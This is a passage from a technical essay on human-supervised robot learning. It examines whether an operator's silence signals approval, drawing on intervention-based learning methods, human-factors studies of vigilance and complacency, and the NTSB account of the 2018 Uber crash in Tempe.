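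RECAP has a related weakness because its formula, as written, doesn't stop at a takeover. If the operator always repairs a certain mistake, V learns to predict success for such runs, and the only penalty for the mistake is the time the repair takes.

*TORL-VLA* (2026) proposes an "intervention-censored critic" as a remedy. The system adds touch sensors to a vision-language-action model, freezes the model, and trains a small network to refine its movements in chunks of 10 steps, or half a second. Two value functions score each chunk. One is ordinary. The other uses this target:

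$$
y =
\begin{cases}
R - 1 & \text{if the operator controls most of the next chunk}\\
R + \gamma^{10}\, Q(\text{next chunk}) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

R is the reward within the chunk, usually 0, and the second case applies until the run ends. The first case prevents a success after the takeover from adding value to earlier chunks, so the chunk that caused the mistake is worth −1 instead of 0.45. This brings back RLIF's penalty for takeovers alongside a reward for the task.

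The problem was serious in a latch-locking task, where the ordinary value function barely distinguished mistakes from other behavior. It gave an average of 0.33 to robot chunks that didn't lead to a takeover and 0.25 to chunks just before one. The censored function gave averages of 0.07 and −1.00. It had trained on the same chunks, however, so this near-perfect separation is weaker evidence than the change in the robot's behavior. In the last 50 training episodes, the average number of takeovers was 7.5 with the censored function and 13.1 without it, and the share of episodes with no takeover was 40% compared with 12%.

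The final policy placed a cup, locked a latch and moved an egg in sequence in 28 of 30 trials. The method of *RL Token* (2026), which also refines the actions of a frozen model, succeeded in 23, but it had no touch input during refinement. A fairer comparison removes only the censored function. Without it, each part of the task succeeded in 26 to 28 of 30 trials, a small but consistent drop from 29 or 30 with the full system.

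The remedy is also incomplete. The ordinary value function still guides the policy, and it still misplaces credit. The censored value function only discourages refinements that it scores below the frozen model's own action. This may be a sensible compromise, since Pronovost and colleagues found that treating every stop as the end of the run can make a policy collapse. The cut also seems to have missed most takeovers. The last 100 latch episodes contained about 1,070 takeovers, but the researchers report that the cut applied to only 165 chunks in the whole latch dataset. Many corrections may have been too short to fill half of a chunk.

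### Newer systems and their labeling rules

Several systems from 2026 train vision-language-action models on the robot in similar ways. In *RL Token*, a value function learns from stored chunks of actions, while a second term keeps the policy close to the frozen model's proposals. *BEE* also scores whole chunks on top of a frozen model. In *EXPO-FT*, the operator intervenes often at first but not at all by the end, when every step is silent. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* uses no interventions, and its robots practice alone once demonstrations have brought them to a success rate of about 30%. No operator could have objected during those runs, so silence carries no information and only the reward can distinguish good behavior from bad.

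The table compares the rules of the main methods described so far.

| Method | Silent steps | Takeover steps |
|---|---|---|
| EIL | Label as good enough, except just before a takeover | Rank the operator's action above all others |
| IWR | Copy | Copy, as half of each batch |
| Sirius | Copy with a lower weight, and drop those just before a takeover | Copy, with half of the total weight |
| RLIF | Score by whether a takeover follows | Score in the same way |
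| HG-DAgger | Discard | Copy |
| Guo and colleagues | Discard | Learn the difference from the frozen model's action |
| HIL-SERL | Score by outcome | Score by outcome, but sample more often |
| RECAP | Score by progress toward success | Label as positive |
| *TORL-VLA* | Score by outcome, with a penalty and a cut at takeovers | Copy, and also score by outcome |

### What the two approaches lose

HG-DAgger would discard 5,400 of the 6,000 steps in the dishwasher session, and the discarded share grows as the robot improves. In the last round of the driving experiment, Kelly and colleagues collected fewer expert steps than planned because the policy had learned to avoid unsafe situations. If a robot needs only one takeover an hour, the method has almost nothing to learn from, even though the robot may still be slow or clumsy. The counterexample by Spencer and colleagues showed that the method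 also has no direct way to learn to avoid the situations that lead to takeovers.

Outcome scoring uses the whole record, but a person or a detector has to judge the outcome. For π\*0.6, people rated each episode on several aspects of quality. HIL-SERL's detectors take less human effort and are generally more than 95% accurate, but they have to judge every step. If a detector wrongly reports success on 1% of images and a run contains 100 images, the chance of at least one false success is 63% if errors are independent. Errors on neighboring images usually coincide, so the real figure would be lower, but reinforcement learning favors any behavior that triggers these errors. Luo and colleagues sometimes collect extra examples to fix them. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, by Luo, Bai and colleagues, warns that an automated check can miss what it doesn't sense, and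 that training can then reinforce faulty behavior on a real machine, where the damage may be permanent.

A correct label can also leave out something important. Wan and colleagues note that robot behavior varies in safety and quality, which a single success-or-failure label doesn't capture. Designers can include some harms in the definition of success. An espresso run fails if the robot spills the coffee, and an egg has to arrive without visible damage. The egg condition accounted for three of the five failures of the *RL Token* method on that task, in which the gripper crushed the egg. HIL-SERL's designers similarly added a small penalty for opening and closing the gripper unnecessarily. But someone has to think of each harm beforehand. A success detector for the dishwasher would reject the tilted mug only if its training examples included tilted mugs labeled as failures.

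Operators can object to harms nobody listed, but a pure outcome score makes little use of their objections. Suppose the arm scrapes a plate along the rack on its way to a free slot. The operator takes over, lifts the plate clear and puts it in the slot. HIL-SERL stores the operator's movement as a good example but doesn't penalize the scraping. If the arm later scrapes a plate but still gets it into the slot, it receives the full reward.

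## Whether operators who do not intervene approve or only tolerate

An outcome score ignores the absence of intervention, which loses information only if operators express an opinion by leaving the robot alone. Suppose the dishwasher arm lowers a mug, hesitates, backs off and tries again, and the operator doesn't intervene. The log looks the same whether the operator thinks the arm is doing well, thinks a clumsy attempt isn't worth a takeover, is waiting to see whether the arm recovers, or doesn't know whether they are supposed to step in at this point.

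### When silence counts as consent

Political philosophers have long argued about whether people who live under a government without objecting have consented to it. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, starts from a simpler case. A chairman moves the next board meeting to Tuesday, asks for objections and hears none. Simmons holds that the members have consented, provided that five conditions are met. A robot operator meets some of them better than others:

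| Condition for silence to count as consent | The dishwasher operator |
|---|---|
| The person is aware of the situation and knows it calls for consent | Knows the arm is running, but perhaps not that the software treats inaction as approval |
| There is a reasonable period for objecting, and a known way to do it | Knows how to take over, but nobody invites objections and each step lasts a tenth of a second |
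| The point at which it becomes too late to object is clear | Usually has no idea |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | Depends on the controls |
| Objecting does not have very bad consequences | Usually true |

The least obvious problem is that operators have a deadline for objecting. EIL uses a 15-step window, so at ten steps a second the operator has 1.5 seconds to object to a given step. If they take 2 seconds to react, EIL will label the movement that alarmed them as good. A longer window would fix this case, but the operator still wouldn't know when it ended.

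To illustrate that objecting must be easy for silence to count as consent, Simmons imagines a board whose members can object only by turning a perfect back handspring. An operator with a 3D mouse under their hand can object easily, but a controller on the far side of the room is a real obstacle, which MILE represents as an effort cost. Simmons also says that mere nervousness about speaking up doesn't cancel consent. By his standard, an operator who stays silent because they dislike interrupting a colleague's experiment has still consented, even though their silence is poor evidence that they liked what they saw.

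Simmons treats consent as an act, separate from an attitude of approval. A board member who dislikes Tuesday meetings but stays quiet when one is proposed has still consented to it. That consent is enough to settle whether the meeting may go ahead, or whether a robot arm may keep moving. But a learning method needs evidence of approval, and meeting all five of Simmons's conditions for tacit consent would not establish it.

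In *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, Davis (2017) defends a reading of John Locke on which tacit consent is a reasonable presumption of actual consent that other evidence can rebut. This is a more promising model for robot learning. The learner would provisionally label a step good if the operator stayed silent, and remove the label if the run failed or the operator later complained. EIL has no such procedure and reuses its labels in every later round of training.

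### Operators who have instructions to stay out

Researchers sometimes tell operators not to intervene. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, found that the timing of interventions strongly affected training with HIL-SERL and a similar method, so they wrote a procedure for their operators. The operator completes the first three to five episodes by hand. After that, if the robot deviates severely, for example by wandering off when it should approach a trash bin, the operator lets it explore until time runs out. If the robot deviates severely twice at the same place, the operator intervenes earlier in the next episode.

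This makes sense for a method that scores behavior by its outcome, because the robot learns what its bad actions lead to. In the trash-bin task, success earns a reward of 10 and each step without success earns a reward of −0.05, so a run that times out at the 90-step limit scores about −4.5 before discounting. But if that run ended without intervention, EIL would label all 90 steps as good enough, and RLIF would give the run a perfect score of 0. Anyone who reuses intervention data from another laboratory therefore needs to know what the operators were told, although Zhao and colleagues concede that people can't follow the procedure strictly.

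Takeovers can be misleading too. In *SHaRe-RL* (2025), a system for industrial assembly, operators can take over to deliberately create rare failures so that the robot learns to recover from them. RLIF would penalize the robot's last step before such a takeover, even if nothing was wrong with it.

### What people react to when they take over

Teegavarapu and colleagues measured what precedes a takeover. Each of their eight participants supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL, totaling 24 runs and about 200,000 steps. The researchers had separately trained a strong reference policy for each task, along with its value functions Q\* and V\*. This let them compare the robot's action at any step with the best one available.

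The robot's actions scored nearly the same at takeovers as elsewhere, although they should have scored worse at takeovers if people were responding to bad actions. Progress did differ. The researchers measured it as the change in V\* over the previous k steps, and V\* had typically leveled off or fallen before a takeover.

This is awkward for any method that labels single steps. If the actions just before a takeover are about as good as the ones that operators leave alone, calling the first group bad and the second good gives the robot little information about either. The participants seem to have been judging how the last stretch had gone. Teegavarapu and colleagues turn this into a simple model of the operator:

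$$
P(\text{takeover}) =
\begin{cases}
\alpha & \text{when } g < \delta\\
\beta & \text{when } g \ge \delta
\end{cases}
$$

Here g is the change in V\* over the last k steps, δ is a threshold, and α is larger than β. Unlike MILE's formula, the model can represent a person who waits. The model's best settings were a window of k = 9 steps and a threshold of δ = −0.158. The paper describes the trigger as stagnation, but the threshold is negative, so an arm that stands still doesn't reach it. In these tasks V\* is roughly 0.99 to the power of the number of steps still needed. A drop from 0.80 to 0.64 over nine steps would mean that the number of steps still needed had risen from about 22 to about 44, which is more like a setback, such as losing hold of an object, than a stall.

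Another reason for caution is that the study's protocol told participants to intervene when they judged the robot to be unsuccessful or making insufficient progress, so they may have watched for progress because they were instructed to. The model also predicts individual takeovers poorly, with a hit rate of 17.5%. It is better at ranking learning methods, and its ranking of six methods matched the one from tests with real people exactly (a rank correlation of 1.0). Six methods can be ordered in 720 ways, so the match is unlikely to be luck, though methods with close success rates could easily swap places if the tests were repeated.

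Depending on the participant, the human's action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Measured by V\*, 30.1% of takeovers left the arm further from its goal than before. All eight participants were familiar with teleoperation, so ordinary users might do worse. An operator who knows their corrections may not help has a good reason to leave a struggling robot alone. Their decision not to intervene then reflects their own skill with the controls as much as the robot's performance.

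Q-OIL, the training method that came out of the study, scores the robot's own steps by the task reward alone, so it doesn't count a lack of intervention as either approval or tolerance. Takeover steps earn a small bonus, 0.025 in the main settings, which encourages the robot to explore where the operator went. RLIF instead penalizes the robot step before a takeover.

A bonus for takeovers could train the robot to get into trouble. With a discount of 0.99, a takeover of 20 steps would add about 0.45 to the value of the step leading into it. Q-OIL prevents this with two value functions. One is trained only on the task reward. The other adds the bonus for the current step but uses the first function's estimate of future value, so the bonus doesn't affect the value of the steps before the takeover. Those steps get neither credit nor blame for the takeover, which fits the finding that the actions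 there were no worse than usual.

With people supervising two simulated tasks, Q-OIL learned faster than the other methods. RLIF, which penalizes takeovers, failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. HIL-SERL also failed, although it has no such penalty, so the penalty alone can't explain the failures.

### Experienced operators wait longer

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched four recorded runs of a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Eleven were novices, 11 had some background in robotics or AI, and five had substantial experience. Each participant could intervene once per run by placing a waypoint on the map for the robot to drive to. Everyone saw the same recording until they intervened, so any difference in timing came from the participants.

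Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups. They reacted to visible signs, such as the robot stopping or getting close to a wall. The others more often let the robot try to free itself. One participant with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because "it sometimes figures out an issue after that amount of time."

If the operator at the dishwasher waited 10 seconds, the log would gain 100 steps. EIL would label the first 85 as good and the last 15 as bad, although the operator thought throughout that the arm was in trouble. When the robot is visibly struggling, a novice's silence may be better evidence of approval than an expert's, because a novice who disapproved would probably have stepped in already.

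The robot covered more ground after interventions by the two more experienced groups than after those by novices, whose help made no significant difference compared with leaving the robot alone. The experienced operators' willingness to wait before intervening made them better supervisors, but it would also have made their silence a less reliable sign of approval in training data.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Differences between tunnels explained about four times as much of the variation in timing as expertise did. The statistical test treated all 108 interventions as independent, though each person made four, and only five people were experts. The limit of one intervention also gave people a reason to save it. A dishwasher operator can take over as often as they like, so they have less reason to hold back.

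The study also offers some evidence that operators are unsure when to step in. All but two participants said they would help if the robot asked, and the other two had no preference. Most participants, especially the novices, wanted the robot to ask. People who expect a robot to ask for help may assume it doesn't need any if it doesn't ask.

### Weak robots may get the benefit of the doubt

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) varied the robot instead of the operator. Sixty people each supervised 64 attempts by a robot arm to put colored shapes into matching holes, and could push the arm onto a better path by hand. Without help, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the other half. Its movements were direct, exaggerated so that the target was obvious early, or misleading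 about the target. Participants believed that the arm was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but it followed a fixed plan and everyone received the maximum payment.

The researchers expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it later. They corrected it earlier:

| Movement | Time to correction, competent robot | Time to correction, weak robot | Path remaining, competent robot | Path remaining, weak robot |
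|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated | 13.6 s | 14.8 s | 16% | 4% |
| Direct | 13.5 s | 14.3 s | 14% | 5% |

Misleading movements showed no such difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give a weak one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. Needless corrections may explain part of the gap, because they have to happen before the arm arrives, and the competent robot made more attempts that would have succeeded if people had not interrupted.

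A correction after 14.8 seconds is very late for a method that treats a lack of intervention as approval. At ten steps a second, EIL would label the first 133 steps good and only the 15 just before the correction bad, even if the arm had been heading for the wrong hole for much of that time.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) argued that people judge a learner against its current ability. A trainer may praise a flawed action because it is an improvement, then punish the same action once the learner can do better. An operator who behaves this way would let a robot arm tilt mugs in the first week, then take over when it does the same in the third. Software that keeps all the old data would then train on conflicting labels for the same action.

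Wang and colleagues also report how often people misjudged the robot, but their figures are inconsistent with each other. According to the paper, participants failed to correct 11.3% of the weak robot's failures and 2.8% of the competent robot's, and needlessly corrected 2.0% of the weak robot's successes and 9.8% of the competent robot's. Of the attempts they left alone, 4.1% were failures with the weak robot and 7.1% with the competent one. Wang and colleagues conclude that a lack of correction is a less reliable sign of approval when the robot is competent.

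The weak robot had 48 failures and 16 successes per participant. Missing 11.3% of the failures leaves 5.4 of them uncorrected, along with 15.7 successes. Failures would then make up about 26% of the uncorrected attempts, not 4.1%. The same calculation for the competent robot gives 1%, not 7.1%.

The numbers fit much better if the paper has swapped the two rates. Suppose people missed 4.1% of the weak robot's failures and 7.1% of the competent robot's. Failures would then make up 11% and 2.5% of the uncorrected attempts, close to the 11.3% and 2.8% that the paper gives for the other measure. In that case, people missed a larger share of the competent robot's failures, as the researchers had originally predicted, but an uncorrected attempt was still more likely to be a success when the robot was competent, because it failed less often. The advice about endorsement would be backwards. The figures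 for needless corrections may have the same problem. The timing results don't depend on any of these rates, so they are safer evidence that tolerance shifts with the robot's ability.

### Two operators and one log

Suppose two people supervise the dishwasher arm on alternate shifts. One intervenes when the penalty for the arm's behavior exceeds 2, and the other when it exceeds 5. If the absence of intervention counts as approval, behavior with a penalty of 3 is labeled bad on one shift and good on the next.

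Pooling the shifts doesn't simply average the two standards. Suppose that each behavior lasts 60 steps if nobody interrupts it, that an operator who objects takes over after 15 steps, and that each behavior occurs once per shift. EIL, with its 15-step window, gets these labels:

| Cost of the behavior | Operator with limit 2 | Operator with limit 5 | Good labels | Bad labels | RLIF's average penalty |
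|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Silent | Silent | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Takes over | Silent | 60 | 15 | 0.5 |
| 6 | Takes over | Takes over | 0 | 30 | 1 |

Good labels for the behavior with a cost of 3 outnumber bad ones by four to one, though the operators disagree one to one. The strict operator cuts the behavior short and so produces little evidence against it, while the lenient operator lets the evidence in its favor pile up. If the hinge losses include a margin, each good label pulls the learned cost down as hard as each bad label pushes it up, so the larger group wins. EIL would learn the lenient operator's standard. The strict operator would have to work more than four shifts for every one of the lenient operator's to change that. (Without a margin, a learned cost of exactly 0 satisfies both groups, and the formula doesn't decide the matter.)

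Sirius has a similar problem. It would discard the 15 steps before the strict operator's takeover and copy the 60 steps from the lenient shift. It would still give extra weight to the strict operator's correction, but every remaining example of the robot's own behavior in that situation would come from the lenient shift.

RLIF does better here because its average penalty puts the behavior with a cost of 3 between the other two, which neither operator's labels could do alone. The operators' disagreement is useful as long as both see each behavior about equally often. If the strict operator always works the shift with the awkward pans, the average will depend on the shift schedule as well as the robot's behavior.

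Spencer and colleagues' simulated test of different limits used one limit per run, so it doesn't cover mixed standards. Recording who was supervising would be an easy first step, since the software could then estimate a separate limit for each person. This would not help when one person's standard changes as the robot improves.

### When "good enough" is all that matters

Spencer and colleagues could accept much of this and still defend EIL. They claim only that the robot did well enough that nobody stepped in, not that the operator admired it. They explicitly leave differences between experts, and the operator's trust and state of mind, for later work.

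An operator's tolerance is enough when the robot is loading a plate that could go into any of several free slots. It is also enough when the operator has to live with the result and would be content if the robot never improved. The case for relying on tolerance is weaker when the robot leaves a mug tilted and someone other than the operator unloads the dishwasher.

The defense doesn't cover an operator who is waiting. Someone who gives a stuck arm ten seconds to free itself accepts a short delay followed by a recovery, but does not think being stuck is good enough. EIL cannot represent this because its good-enough region consists of individual state-action pairs. An arm hovering above the rack is in the same state and takes the same action in the first second as in the tenth, but the operator accepts it only at first, so no boundary between pairs can be right both times. Adding recent history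 to the state, such as the time since the arm last made progress, would let EIL classify the two moments differently, but the labels would still need to distinguish waiting from acceptance.

### Asking operators about what they let pass

The direct way to find out whether operators approve is to ask them. Jiang and colleagues did part of this by having participants rate their own timing after each run as early, timely or late. One novice indicated that at least some of their silence was not approval, saying in hindsight of a robot that had stopped moving, "I could have intervened quicker."

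A fuller test would replay short clips to the operator soon after the session. Most would come from randomly chosen silent stretches, with some from just before takeovers for comparison. For each silent clip, the operator would say whether the robot was doing well, was doing badly but not badly enough to bother, or was in trouble that they were waiting for it to get out of. They could also answer that they weren't sure they should step in, or that they hadn't noticed anything. Each clip should stop before the outcome, because seeing the mug end up upright would make the wait look like approval. Showing some of the same clips to every operator would reveal how much their thresholds for stepping in differ.

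At 20 seconds a clip, 100 silent clips would take a little over half an hour. If the operator had been waiting in 15 of them, EIL's good label would probably be wrong for between 9% and 23% of that operator's silent stretches on that task, not counting bad stretches the operator failed to notice.

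## Whether the operator was paying attention

An operator who is reading a message while the arm chips a plate doesn't see the chip, so their failure to intervene shows neither approval nor tolerance. A learning method could allow for missed errors if operators missed a fixed share of them at random, but attention varies within a session and over training. It tends to be lowest when the robot is doing well, which is also when nearly every step in the log has no intervention.

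### Detection declines over a watch

During the Second World War, British radar operators on patrol aircraft missed more German submarines the longer they were on watch, although they were well trained and motivated. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying the problem in 1943. In his laboratory task, people watched a pointer step around a clock-like dial for two hours and reported its rare double steps. The review *Vigilance and Target Detection* says that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Across many later tasks, it was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

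Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, the usual framework, separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell a signal from everything else) from their criterion (how much evidence they want before they report one). A person can also simply stop watching for a while. Suppose the dishwasher operator at first catches 84% of errors and takes over needlessly in 16% of acceptable stretches. Half an hour later, they catch only 69%. The needless takeovers help to show why:

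| What changed | Errors caught | Needless takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (start of the session) | 84% | 16% |
| The operator distinguishes errors less well | 69% | 16% |
| The operator wants more evidence | 69% | 7% |
| The operator isn't watching 18% of the time | 69% | 13% |

An operator who begins to require more evidence before intervening has become more lenient, but their silence still suggests that nothing looked very bad. If the operator isn't watching, their silence provides no information about what the robot did during that time. *Beyond detection rate* criticizes vigilance research for relying on detection rates alone, which can't distinguish these cases.

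Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review 75 years of dispute over why people detect fewer signals the longer they watch. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity dropped by an average of 0.71, measured against the random variation in scores. Critics replied that people in these tasks raise very few false alarms. If they become stricter about reporting a signal, their detections can fall but their false alarms barely can, and the calculation then shows lower sensitivity even if sensitivity hasn't changed. When other researchers reanalyzed a large dataset with a method that estimates lapses of attention separately, the evidence favored lapses over a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate still think it is unwarranted to rule out a loss of sensitivity in every situation.

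The vigilance decrement may also matter less for some robot errors than for others. By 1971, the psychologist Donald Broadbent had concluded that detection doesn't decline for signals that stay visible. An operator can still notice a tilted mug on the rack later, while a scrape may last half a second. Some experiments with complex displays found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout.

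### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even in a short session. This is called the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched images somewhat like airport X-rays. They missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that people often see a rare target but press the "absent" key too quickly. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among other objects, and half of them could correct their previous answer.

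| Displays with a tool | Missed, no corrections | Missed, with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity doesn't affect the miss rate when people can correct themselves. But that group had only ten people, so the rise from 4% to 10% could be a real effect that the test was too small to confirm. A robot operator doesn't have to press a key to say that all is well, so hasty key presses can't explain the errors the operator misses.

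Other evidence suggests that people look or think less thoroughly when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each image as targets become rarer. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of displays and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

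The effect isn't limited to students in laboratories. Fleck and Mitroff cited a radiology study that had found no significant effect of prevalence, but *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe) later found one among expert mammogram readers. The experts missed 30% of cancers when the cases were mixed into their normal clinical work and 12% of the same cases in a set where cancer was common. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* (Song and Wolfe, 2024) studied drivers watching road videos, a task closer to watching a robot. The drivers missed rare hazards even when the hazards were very dangerous.

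People also seem more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An operator who reliably stops a dishwasher-loading robot before collisions may therefore still miss a rare fault, such as a knife placed blade up.

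Prevalence-induced concept change works in the opposite direction. When clear examples of a target become rare, people sometimes widen their idea of what counts as one. An operator who did this would start taking over for small flaws as the robot improved. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) both examine how feedback influences people's standards when targets are rare. Robot operators get feedback on some errors, such as a broken glass, but not on those that leave no visible trace.

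### A better robot and a less attentive operator

People also tend to monitor a machine less when it is reliable, which researchers call automation complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. An operator who answers email beside the dishwasher arm has such a competing task, while one who has nothing else to do may be subject only to the vigilance decrement.

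The term "complacency" is contested. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that what looks like complacency may often be a more complex process of deciding under uncertainty. Checking a machine less often can be sensible if it rarely fails. The distinction matters little for a learning method, because the operator misses the error either way.

Suppose that training halves the arm's errors, but the operator also becomes half as likely to catch each one. Leaving aside needless takeovers, the logs might look like this:

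| Per 1,000 stretches | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 200 | 100 |
| Share the operator catches | 80% | 40% |
| Takeovers | 160 | 40 |
| Missed errors | 40 | 60 |
| Share of silent stretches that are bad | 4.8% | 6.3% |

Takeovers have fallen to a quarter of their earlier level, so the improvement looks twice as large as it is. A team that planned to stop training once takeovers fell below 5% of stretches would stop here, even though the arm still makes errors in 10% of them.

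The number of missed errors has also risen, from 40 to 60, even though the robot has improved. EIL would therefore label more bad stretches as good. RLIF's average penalty for an error would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, so training would do less to discourage the errors the robot still makes.

Fleck and Mitroff's figures without corrections suggest a milder fall in attention. If errors fell from 10% to 2% of stretches, detection would fall from 81% to 69%. Takeovers would then fall by a factor of 5.9, instead of 5 if detection stayed constant, and missed errors would fall from 19 to 6 per 1,000 stretches. The screening game suggests a worse fall. If a particular fault fell from 1% to 0.1% of stretches and operators detected it at the players' rates, takeovers for it would fall by a factor of 34 instead of 10, while missed errors would fall only from 80 to 73 per 100,000 stretches. Neither calculation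 includes the effects of long sessions or competing tasks.

An operator's history with the robot may also affect their attention. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who start with frequent signals continue to do better after the signals become rare. Someone who has supervised the robot since it made frequent mistakes may therefore stay more alert than a newcomer who has only seen it work well.

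Recent studies of robot supervision don't show how far attention falls, because their robots failed too often. Jiang and colleagues showed their participants four tunnel runs, each with a planned failure. Even the competent arm in Wang and colleagues' experiment would have failed in a quarter of its attempts. We can't learn much from either study about someone watching a robot that fails once an hour.

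### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated driving system was in control, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the trip from the car's data, its cameras and the records of video-streaming services.

The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the drive. The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and for 34% of that time she was looking down toward her phone at the bottom of the center console. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same section of road where the crash happened about 23 minutes later. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She last looked down 6 seconds before the impact, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02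 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object and didn't predict her path correctly. When it finally detected an emergency, it delayed braking for a second, as designed, and relied on the operator to act. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

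The operator had last taken control about 19 minutes earlier, when the system warned her that it was disengaging. She soon handed control back, and the car drove itself until the crash. Nothing suggests that Uber trained its software to treat her not intervening as approval, but we can work out the labels this would have produced. At ten steps a second, those 19 minutes contain about 11,500 steps. Her last-moment steering counts as a takeover, so EIL would label the final 15 robot steps bad and all the others good. The steps labeled good would include about four seconds in which the car had detected the pedestrian but didn't recognize the danger. If the operator looked down as often in this period as over the whole drive, nearly 4,000 good labels would come from moments when she wasn't looking at the road.

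RLIF would score the approach to the pedestrian more accurately. With a discount of 0.99, the penalty would give a value of about −0.57 to the step at which the car first detected her. But if the pedestrian had jumped clear and the operator had never looked up, there would have been no takeover, so EIL would have labeled the whole approach good and RLIF would not have penalized it.

A camera facing the Tempe operator recorded her glances, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed such videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's checks identified 18 operators who had used their phones while driving, but she was not among them. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a reward for her overall performance a few months earlier, so there was no reason in her personnel record to doubt that she was watching when she did not intervene.

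The NTSB called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and faulted Uber for doing too little to counter it. It also described the 26.5-second look as deliberate. Uber's instructions were that, in an emergency, operators should intervene only if a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something. Even a fully attentive operator's failure to intervene would therefore not have been evidence that the car was classifying objects correctly.

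### Several robots and one person

In *ThriftyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) had ten participants each supervise three simulated robot arms that had to thread a ring over a cylinder. With HG-DAgger, participants had to watch all three arms and decide when to take over. With three robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until an arm signaled for help. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger send this signal when they predict that the person would choose a different action, while ThriftyDAgger bases the signal on unfamiliarity and the risk of failure. Each session lasted 350 time steps.

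| Method | Tasks completed | Interventions | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 5.1 | 10.6 | No card game |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 |

People completed more tasks when they played cards until ThriftyDAgger called them than when they watched all three arms under HG-DAgger. Letting the robot decide when to call isn't enough, though, since LazyDAgger did no better than HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger did worse.

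The HG-DAgger sessions also show that when one operator supervises several robots, little of the operator's silence can mean approval. On average, participants spent 198 of the 350 time steps steering one of the three arms. During that time, the other two took about 396 steps, nearly half of the 834 that the arms took on their own. If people can watch only one arm at a time, they directly watched at most 152 of the 834 steps, or 18%. Hoque and colleagues didn't treat any of the 834 steps as approved, but EIL or Sirius would have, apart from those just before a takeover.

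### How the robot decides to ask

ThriftyDAgger measures how unfamiliar a situation is by the disagreement among several copies of the policy, much like HG-DAgger's warning signal. It also learns a value function, Q, that estimates the probability of reaching the goal, with a discount for the time it takes. The robot asks for help if either of these conditions holds:

$$
\text{Novelty}(s) > \delta \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1 - Q(s, a) > \beta
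$$

The supervisor sets a budget, such as 1% of steps, and the software chooses the thresholds δ and β so that 1% of the robot's past states exceed each one. The supervisor keeps control until the robot's proposed actions are close to their own and the estimated risk falls below its usual level.

In ThriftyDAgger, as in other robot-gated methods, the operator's silence does not indicate approval. ThriftyDAgger trains its policy only on the steps the operator controlled. It uses the robot's own steps to estimate risk, but evaluates them by whether the robot reached the goal.

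When one person supervised a single arm, ThriftyDAgger's final policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger had also received about twice as many human actions per successful training episode, so better timing may not fully explain the gap. With help available, both methods succeeded in all 20 attempts.

The robot can still fail to ask for help when it should. Its thresholds for asking depend on the budget and the robot's past, not on a fixed standard of safety, so a robot that performs badly will ask about as often as a good one with the same budget. The robot also wouldn't ask about a tilted mug if the arm had tilted many mugs before and the definition of success allowed it.

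### Keeping operators attentive

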